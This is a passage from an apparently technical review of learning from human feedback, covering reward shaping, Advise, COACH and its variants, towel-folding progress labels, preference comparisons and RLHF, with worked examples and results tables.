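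A more serious problem is that I-SABL fits one type to the whole session, although trainers can change. In about 15 percent of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer changed strategy between the first half and the second. One participant described ignoring mistakes throughout but rewarding correct moves only at random once the dog had improved. Suppose a reward-focused trainer praises a turn five times and then falls silent because she is satisfied. With the numbers above, each reward multiplies the odds in favor of the turn by 19 and each silence divides them by about 6.1, so after nine silences the turn would look wrong. I-SABL might revise its estimate of the trainer before this happens, but its model does not include trainers whose silence changes meaning.

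### Adding human reward to a programmed one

When a task has its own reward, the trainer's role is to help the learner succeed sooner. A simple way to use her signals is to convert them into numbers and add them to the programmed reward. But this changes the objective, which may change the best policy. Bahrpeyma gives the example of a 1998 program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers added a reward for progress toward the goal, and the program learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

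Griffith and colleagues had similar trouble when they added human reward to the game scores to compare this approach with Advise. Their Pac-Man went back and forth between neighboring cells until the ghost came close. In Frogger, they had to make each signal from the trainer worth at most 1 point because of loops, although crossing the road was worth 500.

As Bahrpeyma explains, Ng and colleagues responded to the bicycle problem in 1999 with a proof that one kind of extra reward is safe. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

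F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole series of moves, the discounted extra reward is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the learner starts but not on what it does, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. For example, suppose Φ is 1 in one cell and 2 in the next, and γ = 0.9. Stepping forward earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. A robot that starts in the first cell and alternates these steps forever collects a discounted total of −1 in extra reward, the same as one that walks from that cell to the goal. In a task that ends, the designer must also set the potential to zero at every ending.

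The proof guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Whether the learner finds it faster depends on how well the potentials are chosen. In simple learners that store a value for every state and action, this kind of shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate of those values, so good potentials give the learner better estimates to start from.

Human reward rarely has this potential-based form. A potential is a value assigned to each state, so the penalty for leaving a good state must be about as large as the reward for entering it. People who praise a step forward more than they scold a step back break this rule. With γ = 1, a potential-based reward always adds up to zero around a loop, but most trainers in the episodic water-finding experiment created loops with a positive total. Changes in the reward over time are less of an obstacle. Bahrpeyma describes an extension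 of the proof to potentials that change during training, provided the program subtracts the old potential of the state it leaves and adds the new potential of the state it enters.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning whatever advice people give into a suitable potential, and claimed that it preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the best policy, and that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit. According to Bahrpeyma, the alternative that Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaves the reward unchanged. It uses the advice only when the learner chooses an action and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero, so under certain conditions even misleading advice does no lasting harm.

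### Influencing the choice of action

Knox and Stone had reached a similar conclusion by experiment. In 2010 they studied learners that received a programmed reward after human training, and in 2012 learners that received both at once. Griffith and colleagues report that Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining the two signals, and that action biasing and control sharing, neither of which changes the reward, consistently did best.

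In *action biasing*, the learner picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a)

where Q is its estimate of the return from the programmed reward, H is the human reward for the action, and B controls the trainer's influence. In *control sharing*, the learner takes the action with the highest human reward with probability B, and otherwise follows its own policy. In the version that Griffith and colleagues tested, B rises when the trainer gives feedback and then decays. *Reward shaping*, by contrast, adds B × H to the programmed reward itself.

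With reward shaping, a farsighted learner adds up the human reward, so a loop that earns 0.5 of it per move can come to outweigh the goal. When the same 0.5 only biases the choice of action, it counts once, for the current action, and the learner's estimates of the programmed return contain no human reward. The bias can still be large enough to keep the learner in a loop, but once B has decayed, the learner pursues the original task again. After reward shaping, the value estimates still contain human reward, and the learner needs more experience to correct them.

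*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) cites Knox and Stone's 2010 results and Thomaz and Breazeal's as evidence that people's feedback works better as information about the policy than as reward. The comparison by Griffith and colleagues only partly supports this. Their Pac-Man scores are below, on the scale where 0 means no improvement over a learner without a trainer.

| Labels from the simulated trainer | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
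|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, 100% right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| All actions, 55% right | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| 10% of actions, 100% right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 50% of actions, 80% right | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |

(The original table and text disagree about which of the two middle conditions is which. The rows here follow the text.)

Action biasing did better than reward shaping in all four conditions, and in all four in Frogger as well, though often by very little. But control sharing did worse than reward shaping every time. So besides keeping human reward out of the programmed reward, the learner must give the trainer the right amount of influence. Control sharing gave her far too much when her labels were poor.

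Advise calculates this amount from C and the number of labels, whereas the other methods need settings for the size of a reward and for how quickly B rises and falls. Griffith and colleagues tuned these settings for perfect feedback and didn't retune them for unreliable labels, so action biasing might have done better on those labels with other settings. Advise also received the true value of C, which no one would know in practice. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states in the trainer's records, Advise still sped up learning, but the other three methods had almost no effect, apparently because the trainer's influence decayed before the learner had made much progress.

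In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma sorts current methods into four classes by what they do to the task's reward. Some add to it, some replace it, and some redistribute it over time or recalculate it for a different goal. The rest leave it alone and influence another part of learning, such as the choice of action. Advise belongs to this last class, while TAMER replaces the reward. Only additive methods can rely directly on the proof for potential-based shaping, and Bahrpeyma's selection includes no additive method that changes in response to a live trainer. GUIDE seems to be one, but its ratings do not take the form of potentials, so the proof's guarantee does not cover it. It still did well in its maze tasks, so added rewards can be useful without that guarantee.

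*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) classifies methods differently, by where advice enters the learner. Advice can enter as preferences among actions, as numerical reward, as a direct influence on the choice of action, or as part of the policy. Action biasing and Advise fall into different groups, although both leave the task's reward unchanged.

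### What a label leaves out

A "wrong" label rules out one action and leaves the learner to guess among the others. If people are going to comment on actions, it may be better to let them name the right one. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment by Krening and Feigh in which action advice took less training time than right-or-wrong feedback, led to better performance and gave people a better experience.

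Labels also discard the strength of the feedback. A trainer may tap the punishment key when a robot scratches a table and hold it down when the robot heads for the stairs, but Advise and SABL interpret both signals as "wrong". Loftin and colleagues chose this because a strong signal may reflect frustration or a general impression of the learner instead of the importance of one action. They suggest that a program could treat strong signals as more reliable labels. Even then, a trainer could not convey that two actions are both acceptable but one is slightly better.

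The original Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state. In a state the trainer has never seen, Δ = 0 and every action has a probability of 0.5, however many labels she has given elsewhere. This is manageable on a small Pac-Man board but not in a game as large as Tetris. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that estimates from the labels whether an action is right, so what it learns in one state can apply to similar ones. On average it matched or outperformed other methods, but only with simulated feedback. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2018) uses language to apply guidance to unseen environments, and its method did better than ordinary policy shaping in Frogger.

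Another solution is to assume that the trainer has a goal. In the larger grid world, Loftin and colleagues gave SABL a list of 48 possible destinations and four possible rules about which obstacles to avoid. This made 192 candidate behaviors, each with a complete policy. A label in one cell then changed the probability of every candidate, so the learner could infer something about cells it had never visited. This works only if the trainer's goal is on the list and the learner can work out how to reach each goal.

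Finally, both algorithms assume that whether an action is right depends on the state and not on how well the learner currently behaves. But in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, whether trainers rewarded or punished the virtual dog's detour depended on how the dog had behaved before. Suppose a trainer rewards the detour three times while the dog is behaving badly and punishes it three times once the dog has improved. With C = 0.8, Advise gives a 98 percent probability that the detour is right after the three rewards. After the three punishments, Δ is back to zero and the probability is 50 percent, as if the trainer had never given any feedback. Yet she may have been consistently rewarding improvement, which is how an algorithm called COACH interprets her signals.

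## Treating reward as a comparison with the learner's current behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) after their experiment with the virtual dog, on the premise that human feedback resembles the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its current policy from s onward. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values in s, weighted by how often the learner picks each action there.

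Suppose three actions in some state are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the learner already behaves well everywhere else, so these values don't change as it learns. Each action's advantage still changes, because V changes.

| What the learner does in this state | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always picks the worst | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Picks the worst and the middle equally often | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
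| Nearly always picks the middle | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Nearly always picks the best | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action earns +1 when the learner usually picks the worst one, and −1 once it has settled on the best. As the learner adopts any action, praise for that action fades to 0 because V approaches the action's value.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional behavior trainers learn to give feedback of this kind. They praise a good action less as it becomes habitual, match the strength of feedback to the size of the improvement, and reward a mediocre action when it is a step forward but punish it once the learner has improved. Because praise fades, training can pass into ordinary use without a formal end. Rewarding partial improvements guides the learner even when there are too many possible behaviors to try.

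### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH is a version of an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. The learner normally uses the critic's estimates to adjust the policy. COACH uses the trainer's feedback instead, which can work because of the policy gradient theorem.

Let π(s, a) be the probability that the learner picks action a in state s, and θ the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. If ρ is the expected return, the theorem gives the direction in which to change θ to increase ρ fastest:

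∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ, and d(s) measures how often the learner visits s, with later visits counting for less. The learner can't try every action in every state before each update. But multiplying and dividing by π(s, a) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions the learner actually picks:

Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a) = Σₐ π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)] × Q(s, a)

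A single action therefore gives an estimate that is right on average. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the learner trying some actions less often than others.

The learner can also subtract from Q any amount v(s) that is the same for every action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the amount has no effect on the total:

Σₐ ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) × ∇(Σₐ π(s, a)) = v(s) × ∇1 = 0

Subtracting V(s) leaves the advantage. An ordinary critic estimates the advantage from the programmed reward, as r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the trainer's feedback f is already an advantage, the learner needs neither the programmed reward nor the critic:

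change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Suppose the learner in the example picks the worst, middle and best actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then V is 1.3, and the middle action has an advantage of 0.7. The learner turns scores into probabilities with the softmax, a common method, and α is 1. If it tries the middle action once and receives feedback of +0.7, the probability of the middle action rises to about 0.25 and the probability of the worst falls to about 0.62. V is now about 1.5, so the next feedback for the middle action should be only about +0.5.

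### What convergence requires

The argument holds if the trainer's feedback, averaged over her random errors, satisfies

average of f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

for some v(s) that does not depend on the action. She can be too generous or too strict by any amount, provided it is the same for every action in that state. She must get the differences between actions right. The learner must also choose its actions at random according to π, since the averaging step depends on it. Even then, COACH is only sure to reach a *local* optimum, a policy that no small change to θ would improve. A very different policy might be much better.

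If a reward-focused trainer gives only +1 or silence, and a punishment-focused one gives only silence or −1, their signals differ by exactly 1 for every action. Because v(s) can be added freely, this difference doesn't change the basic COACH update on average. Unlike I-SABL, the program doesn't have to work out which kind of trainer it has.

Most trainers have only two keys, though, so they can give the sign of the advantage but not its size. While V is below 2 in the example, the middle and best actions both receive +1, and COACH cannot distinguish them. Once V passes 2, the middle action receives −1 and only the best receives +1. The learner probably still learns the best action eventually, but the convergence argument no longer guarantees it.

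Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH algorithm ignores the discount factor γ. It gives late updates in an episode as much weight as early ones, as if γ were 1. In their example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 at once. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, or γ > 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges whether the feedback is an advantage, an ordinary reward for each step, or a label of 1 for correct actions and 0 for others. The guarantee is again local, and the algorithm may also stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead upward.

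The proof for labels assumes that a learner that always acts correctly receives a 1 at every step forever. In an episodic task where feedback stops at the goal, E-COACH would have the same incentive to delay reaching the goal that Kermitbot had. For trainers who just want the task done and have no discount factor in mind, this seems a bigger problem than the missing γ.

### The real-time version

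To allow for the trainer's reaction time, Real-time COACH applies each signal to the action the robot took a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets one signal affect all of them:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how slowly the record fades. When the trainer is silent, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

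If the feedback is an advantage, the trace adds noise but no bias when it credits earlier actions with later feedback. Shah and colleagues' proof uses the fact that the advantages of later actions average zero under the current policy, whatever the learner did before. If the trainer instead keeps praising every good step, the later signals don't average zero, and the trace credits earlier actions with all the praise that follows. With λ close to 1, COACH then maximizes the sum of human reward, which makes positive circuits attractive again.

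MacGlashan and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter on an 8×5 grid with a goal and some forbidden cells. They compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes the return, using three kinds of simulated feedback. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each kind of feedback.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
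| The same, plus +1 for each correct move | Failed because of positive circuits | Learned well, slightly faster than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage under the learner's current policy | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 rounds | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH did well with two of the three kinds and, when given a trace, tolerably with the third. But the simulated trainer computed advantages from the learner's exact policy, which no person could do. The other algorithms' failures may also depend on the setting, because Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback that Shah and colleagues tried in a 10×10 grid.

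### Training a TurtleBot

The physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, and the program applied each signal to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in just under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still kept more than 80 percent of its share.

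One person trained the robot, a co-author of the study. He or she taught it five behaviors:

- approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- back off from a near ball and turn away from a far one
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- go to the cylinder

COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. For the last, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then led it to the cylinder with the ball and pressed +4. Because the trace was long, the +4 applied to the whole approach, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

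TAMER learned the first three behaviors but not the last two. It kept forgetting earlier lessons, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case to show why. They trained the robot to stay still in front of the ball with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward.

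The reward itself had caused the mistake. Suppose the model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying is lower than predicted, so the model lowers its prediction toward 1. When the prediction drops below 3, the robot drives forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely.

This is a weakness in predicting the size of human reward, regardless of how many people took part. The rest of the comparison is less informative because the trainer knew how the algorithms worked and deliberately faded the praise, which suits COACH, and because luring relies on a long trace, which TAMER doesn't have. The robot also used a variant of the update that adjusts the scores of actions directly and learns faster, so the convergence argument doesn't strictly apply to it.

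### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to learners that see only a screen. In a room in the video game *Minecraft*, the learner had to walk to a gold block or patrol the walls clockwise. Two of the researchers trained it with fewer than 100 feedback signals per task, in 10 to 15 minutes.

Like Deep TAMER, the program learned to compress images in advance. It stored each signal with up to ten steps of the behavior that led to it, and kept learning from these recordings. It also favored policies that spread probability over several actions. The original COACH, run for comparison, sometimes gave one action a probability so close to 1 that no amount of punishment could change it, because the gradient for such an action in the update formula is near 0.

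Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block, while the original COACH often failed. On patrol, Deep COACH circled the room more steadily than Deep TAMER. It sometimes briefly forgot the behavior late in training but usually recovered after a few more updates, whereas some Deep TAMER runs never recovered. The trainers gave less and less feedback as Deep COACH improved, and almost none once it patrolled correctly, as expected if feedback reflects the advantage. But the trainers had built the algorithm on that assumption, so their habits are weak evidence for it. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later.

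### Do people really give advantages?

To give an exact advantage, a trainer would need to know how likely the learner is to pick each action. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that she would have to "peer inside" the learner to know this, and that in practice she estimates its policy from its behavior. Deep COACH makes estimating the policy harder because it always takes its most probable action, to avoid confusing the trainer with random changes of direction. A learner that gives left a probability of 40 percent and its next choice 35 percent therefore looks the same as one that is certain of left. Always taking the most probable action also violates the condition that the learner choose its actions at random. Arumugam and colleagues accept this violation because it makes the learner easier to train.

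A more basic difficulty is that people in the virtual-dog experiment punished a dog for the detour it always took, although the detour's advantage was zero. Deep COACH also appears to always take the same action in a given state, yet most of the early feedback it received on the way to the gold block was punishment for mistakes. Trainers seem to consider the behavior they want as well as the behavior they are getting. Arumugam and colleagues themselves describe feedback as a judgment relative to the trainer's desired policy, whereas the formula compares an action with the learner's current behavior.

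The desired behavior can't be the only standard either. If people compared each action only with the best one, the three actions in the example would always earn −2, −1 and 0, and nobody would praise the middle one. But people did reward the detour when it was an improvement. Researchers who model how people choose between two clips call an action's shortfall from the best one *regret*. Some mixture of the two standards would fit the dog experiment better than either alone.

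Other trainers don't compare the learner's action with anything, or they compare it with something other than the learner's usual behavior. In the garden-path experiments, people kept rewarding correct moves after the dog had behaved perfectly for days, when every advantage should have been zero or negative. This hardly harms COACH if the trace is short, because correct moves still get more reward than incorrect ones. COACH can therefore work with trainers who don't give advantages, so its successes are poor evidence that human feedback takes that form.

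COACH has more trouble with the trainers who rewarded the dog for being in permissible places. They praised steps toward the house and steps away from it equally, and equal praise cancels out of the update, just as v(s) does, so COACH can't learn from it which way to go. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that these algorithms work only when the feedback fits the algorithms' assumptions. They suggest that future algorithms infer the trainer's style or work with several styles.

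If feedback is a comparison with the learner's behavior, it also goes out of date as that behavior changes. Suppose Deep COACH stored a +1 for the middle action when its policy chose that action with probability 0.1. The learner now nearly always picks the best action and has lowered the middle one's probability to 0.05. When Deep COACH replays the old signal, it multiplies the update by 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5. This corrects for the change in the learner's choices, but not for the change in the feedback the trainer would give. The middle action's advantage is now close to −1, but the stored +1 still pushes the learner toward it.

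This may explain part of the drift that Ji and Chen found in GUIDE's ratings. They plotted each trainer's ratings against the learner's behavior and, in all three tasks, saw no clear relation for most trainers. Trainers who judge improvement would produce such a plot, but so would trainers who are inattentive or slow to react.

### Labels for progress

In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma accepts that live human feedback is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward, but leaves open whether other learning systems become unstable because they confuse the two. Robot developers have also used relative judgments, in a different form. In *ARM* (Advantage Reward Modeling), Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collect these judgments from people who label recordings.

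Their two-armed robot has to pull one towel out of a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box within two minutes. The team recorded 972 attempts, about 20 hours of data. Of these, 809 were expert demonstrations and the rest showed corrections of errors. Annotators compared moments within a recording and marked each interval as progress (+1), regress (−1) or no substantial change (0). In a test, five annotators each labeled 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark where each stage of the task began and ended.

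A reward model learns to predict these labels from five images taken a second apart and the positions of the robot's joints. It also predicts whether the task is complete. By counting back from completion, the program turns the labels into a progress curve P for the whole recording. It then scores each stretch of 32 actions:

gain = (P₃₂ steps later − P now) × (length of this recording ÷ average length)

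The last factor stops short recordings from looking better just because their curves are steeper. The robot then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with larger gains.

| Training method | Success rate | Towels per hour | Neatness (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all recordings equally | 62.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
| SARM, an earlier method that uses labels for stages | 78.5% | 24 | 2.7 |
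| ARM | 99.4% | 32 | 3.6 |

Mao and colleagues also combined the new labels with SARM's way of weighting the recordings and got 92.3 percent. So most of the improvement over SARM came with the labels, though they tested only one task.

ARM's progress labels measure how close the towel is to its final state, regardless of which policy is folding it, so they are not quite advantages, despite the name. If the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, an action's advantage equals the average change in V it causes. A progress label would therefore estimate an advantage if progress meant the current policy's chance of success. In one recording, the robot shifts the towel's edge to prepare for the last fold. Mao and colleagues call this adjustment necessary, but it takes the towel further from its final shape, so the model marks it as regress and lowers the progress estimate from 86.2 to 84.6 percent.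 A trainer who anticipated the next fold might well have rewarded the adjustment.

The labels also avoid several problems of live reward, because the annotators are not reacting to a learner as it improves. Most of the recordings show people operating the robot by remote control. Annotators have no reason to praise the same behavior less over time, and "no change" has its own label, so the program doesn't have to interpret a lack of feedback. Old labels stay valid because they compare two moments in the same recording. For the same reason, they can't be used to teach a robot that a way of folding that was good enough last week no longer is.

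## Asking people to compare behaviors instead of rewarding them

The towel annotators compared moments within a single recording. People can also watch two separate recordings and say which shows the better behavior. Researchers fit a reward model to these answers, then train a learner to maximize the reward that the model predicts. This has become the dominant way to train machines on human judgments, largely because it worked so well for chatbots.

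### From comparisons to a reward model

Most programs fit the reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, and R(B) the sum for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

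Suppose the model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three steps of clip A, and 0.1, 0 and 0.1 for those of clip B. The sums are 1.2 and 0.2, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the person will prefer A. Training then raises the predicted rewards for the clip the person chose and lowers them for the other. The correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip she didn't choose, so it is nearly three times as strong if she chose B (0.73) as if she chose A (0.27). The person never says which step made a clip better, so the model learns this from many comparisons in which similar steps appear in different clips.

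*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from comparisons could work with deep neural networks. The learners needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could reward live. People therefore judged less than 1 percent of the behavior, and a reward model trained on their answers supplied rewards for the rest. They compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them.

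| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to learning from the programmed reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

The backflip best shows the method's value, because it is hard to write a reward for a backflip and nobody can demonstrate one with that body. It took less than an hour of human time. The Atari results varied more. In the driving game *Enduro*, people favored any progress toward passing other cars, and the learner did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. In *Qbert*, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers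 gave the feedback for the backflip and two of the robot tasks.

People had to keep comparing behaviors while the learner trained. When the program collected all its comparisons at the start, from simulated trainers, the reward model had no comparisons covering the situations the learner reached later. In *Pong*, some learners learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

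The method passed to language models as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices. The language model then learns to maximize

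predicted reward − β × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

where β sets the penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, it might find replies that score well but are no longer grammatical. ChatGPT and Llama 2 are among the systems that developers trained in this way.

### What comparisons fix and what they cost

A generous trainer and a strict one score the same behavior differently but may well choose the same clip from a pair. If a trainer's standards rise during the session, they rise for both clips. The trainer can't praise everything, since choosing one clip means passing over the other, and reaction time doesn't matter because the clips are recordings. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

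However, each choice between two clips gives the program only one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is, or whether either clip is good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out that a person who sees two equally poor behaviors can only call them equal. The person comparing clips also has no live contact with the learner, so she can't warn it about the next step, as some trainers try to do with the reward key, or lead it through a task, as the TurtleBot's trainer did with the pink ball. Somebody must also select the clips and organize the labeling as a separate job.

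Comparisons also don't entirely remove the problem of reward that is too positive. They don't determine the overall level of the learned rewards, so a farsighted learner may still have a reason to put off the end of a task. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing endings that depend on behavior. For example, a simulated robot that fell over received a penalty instead of starting over. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that fixed-length tasks may be so common in this research partly because the standard method does badly without them.

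### The reward in a clip or the distance from the best behavior

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning that it falls less short of the best possible behavior. With σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), the two hypotheses are

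partial return: P(A over B) = σ(rewards in A − rewards in B)

regret: P(A over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V* and Q* are like the V and Q of the advantage formula, but they assume that the learner behaves perfectly from then on, whatever it does at present. Regret therefore compares an action with the best one available, while COACH compares it with the learner's usual behavior. If chance plays no part in the task, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, leaving

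regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal five moves away, so the best return it can get from the start, V*(start), is −5. In clip A, the robot moves two steps toward the goal. In clip B, it moves two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Clip A ends three moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula gives A a 98 percent chance of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

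The hypotheses can also predict opposite preferences. For example, one clip might show a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second contains a penalty, so partial return predicts that people will prefer the first.

To see which hypothesis fits people better, the researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers to judge a delivery van's behavior on a 10×10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and paid 1 or 2 dollars per move. Coins and roadblocks changed these amounts slightly. The workers learned the amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Removing those who had misunderstood the task left 50 workers and 1,812 answers.

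| Hypothesis | Prediction error (log loss) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

(The last column is e^−loss.) Regret fits better than partial return, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, so they were considering more than the rewards within the clip.

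The better fit mattered mainly when data were scarce. With fewer than about 100 comparisons, programs that assumed regret learned near-optimal behavior more often than programs that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always learned it. These results include a second batch of answers that the researchers collected solely to help the programs that assumed partial return. Without that batch, those programs did worse than moving at random.

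There is also a theoretical argument for regret. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal chances, and refusing it pays 0. Taking the gamble is best, since it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and refusing is best. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from her answers which action is best, however many she gives. Someone who judges by regret prefers taking the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and refusing it in the second. The researchers prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons are always enough to identify the best behavior.

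However, this proof assumes that people recognize the best behavior when they see it. This is a strong assumption for a task the trainer can't do herself, which is where comparisons are supposed to be most useful. Regret-based programs also have to re-estimate V* and Q* each time they revise the reward model, which takes a lot of computation in large tasks.

### Teaching people to compare differently

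If people can judge clips in more than one way, a designer can try to influence which one they use. Knox and Stone recommended the opposite for live reward, where they wanted the algorithm to fit the trainer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of influencing people's judgments on the delivery task.

The first intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. With about 40 people in each group, both displays made people's answers agree more with the number shown, although nobody had told them to use it. In practice, a designer couldn't show these numbers, because computing them requires the reward function that the program is trying to learn.

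The second was to train people to calculate either partial return or regret. Groups of ten then followed the method they had learned, but the answers based on partial return produced comparatively poor reward models. In a new task with different rewards, only the partial-return training still clearly affected people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people's answers in the new task still fitted regret better than the partial-return group's answers fitted partial return.

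The third was to change the question, with nine people per wording. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the task with random tunnels, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes moved answers significantly toward regret.

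These groups are too small to justify recommending any particular wording, but the results show that a person's answer depends partly on the interface, even when their goal stays the same.

### An advantage mistaken for reward

The partial-return and regret formulas both add up a score for each step and compare the totals, so the same program can fit the scores whichever formula describes people's judgments. It learns a reward if people judge by partial return, but if they judge by regret, it learns the negative of each step's regret, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is called the *optimal advantage*. Knox and colleagues asked what happens when a designer treats the optimal advantage as reward and trains a learner to maximize its sum.

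If the scores are exact, using them as rewards still leads to the best behavior. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so always taking the best action gives the highest possible total, 0, whatever the discount factor. The scores also make learning faster, because each one already accounts for what happens later. In small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned scores than with the task's own reward.

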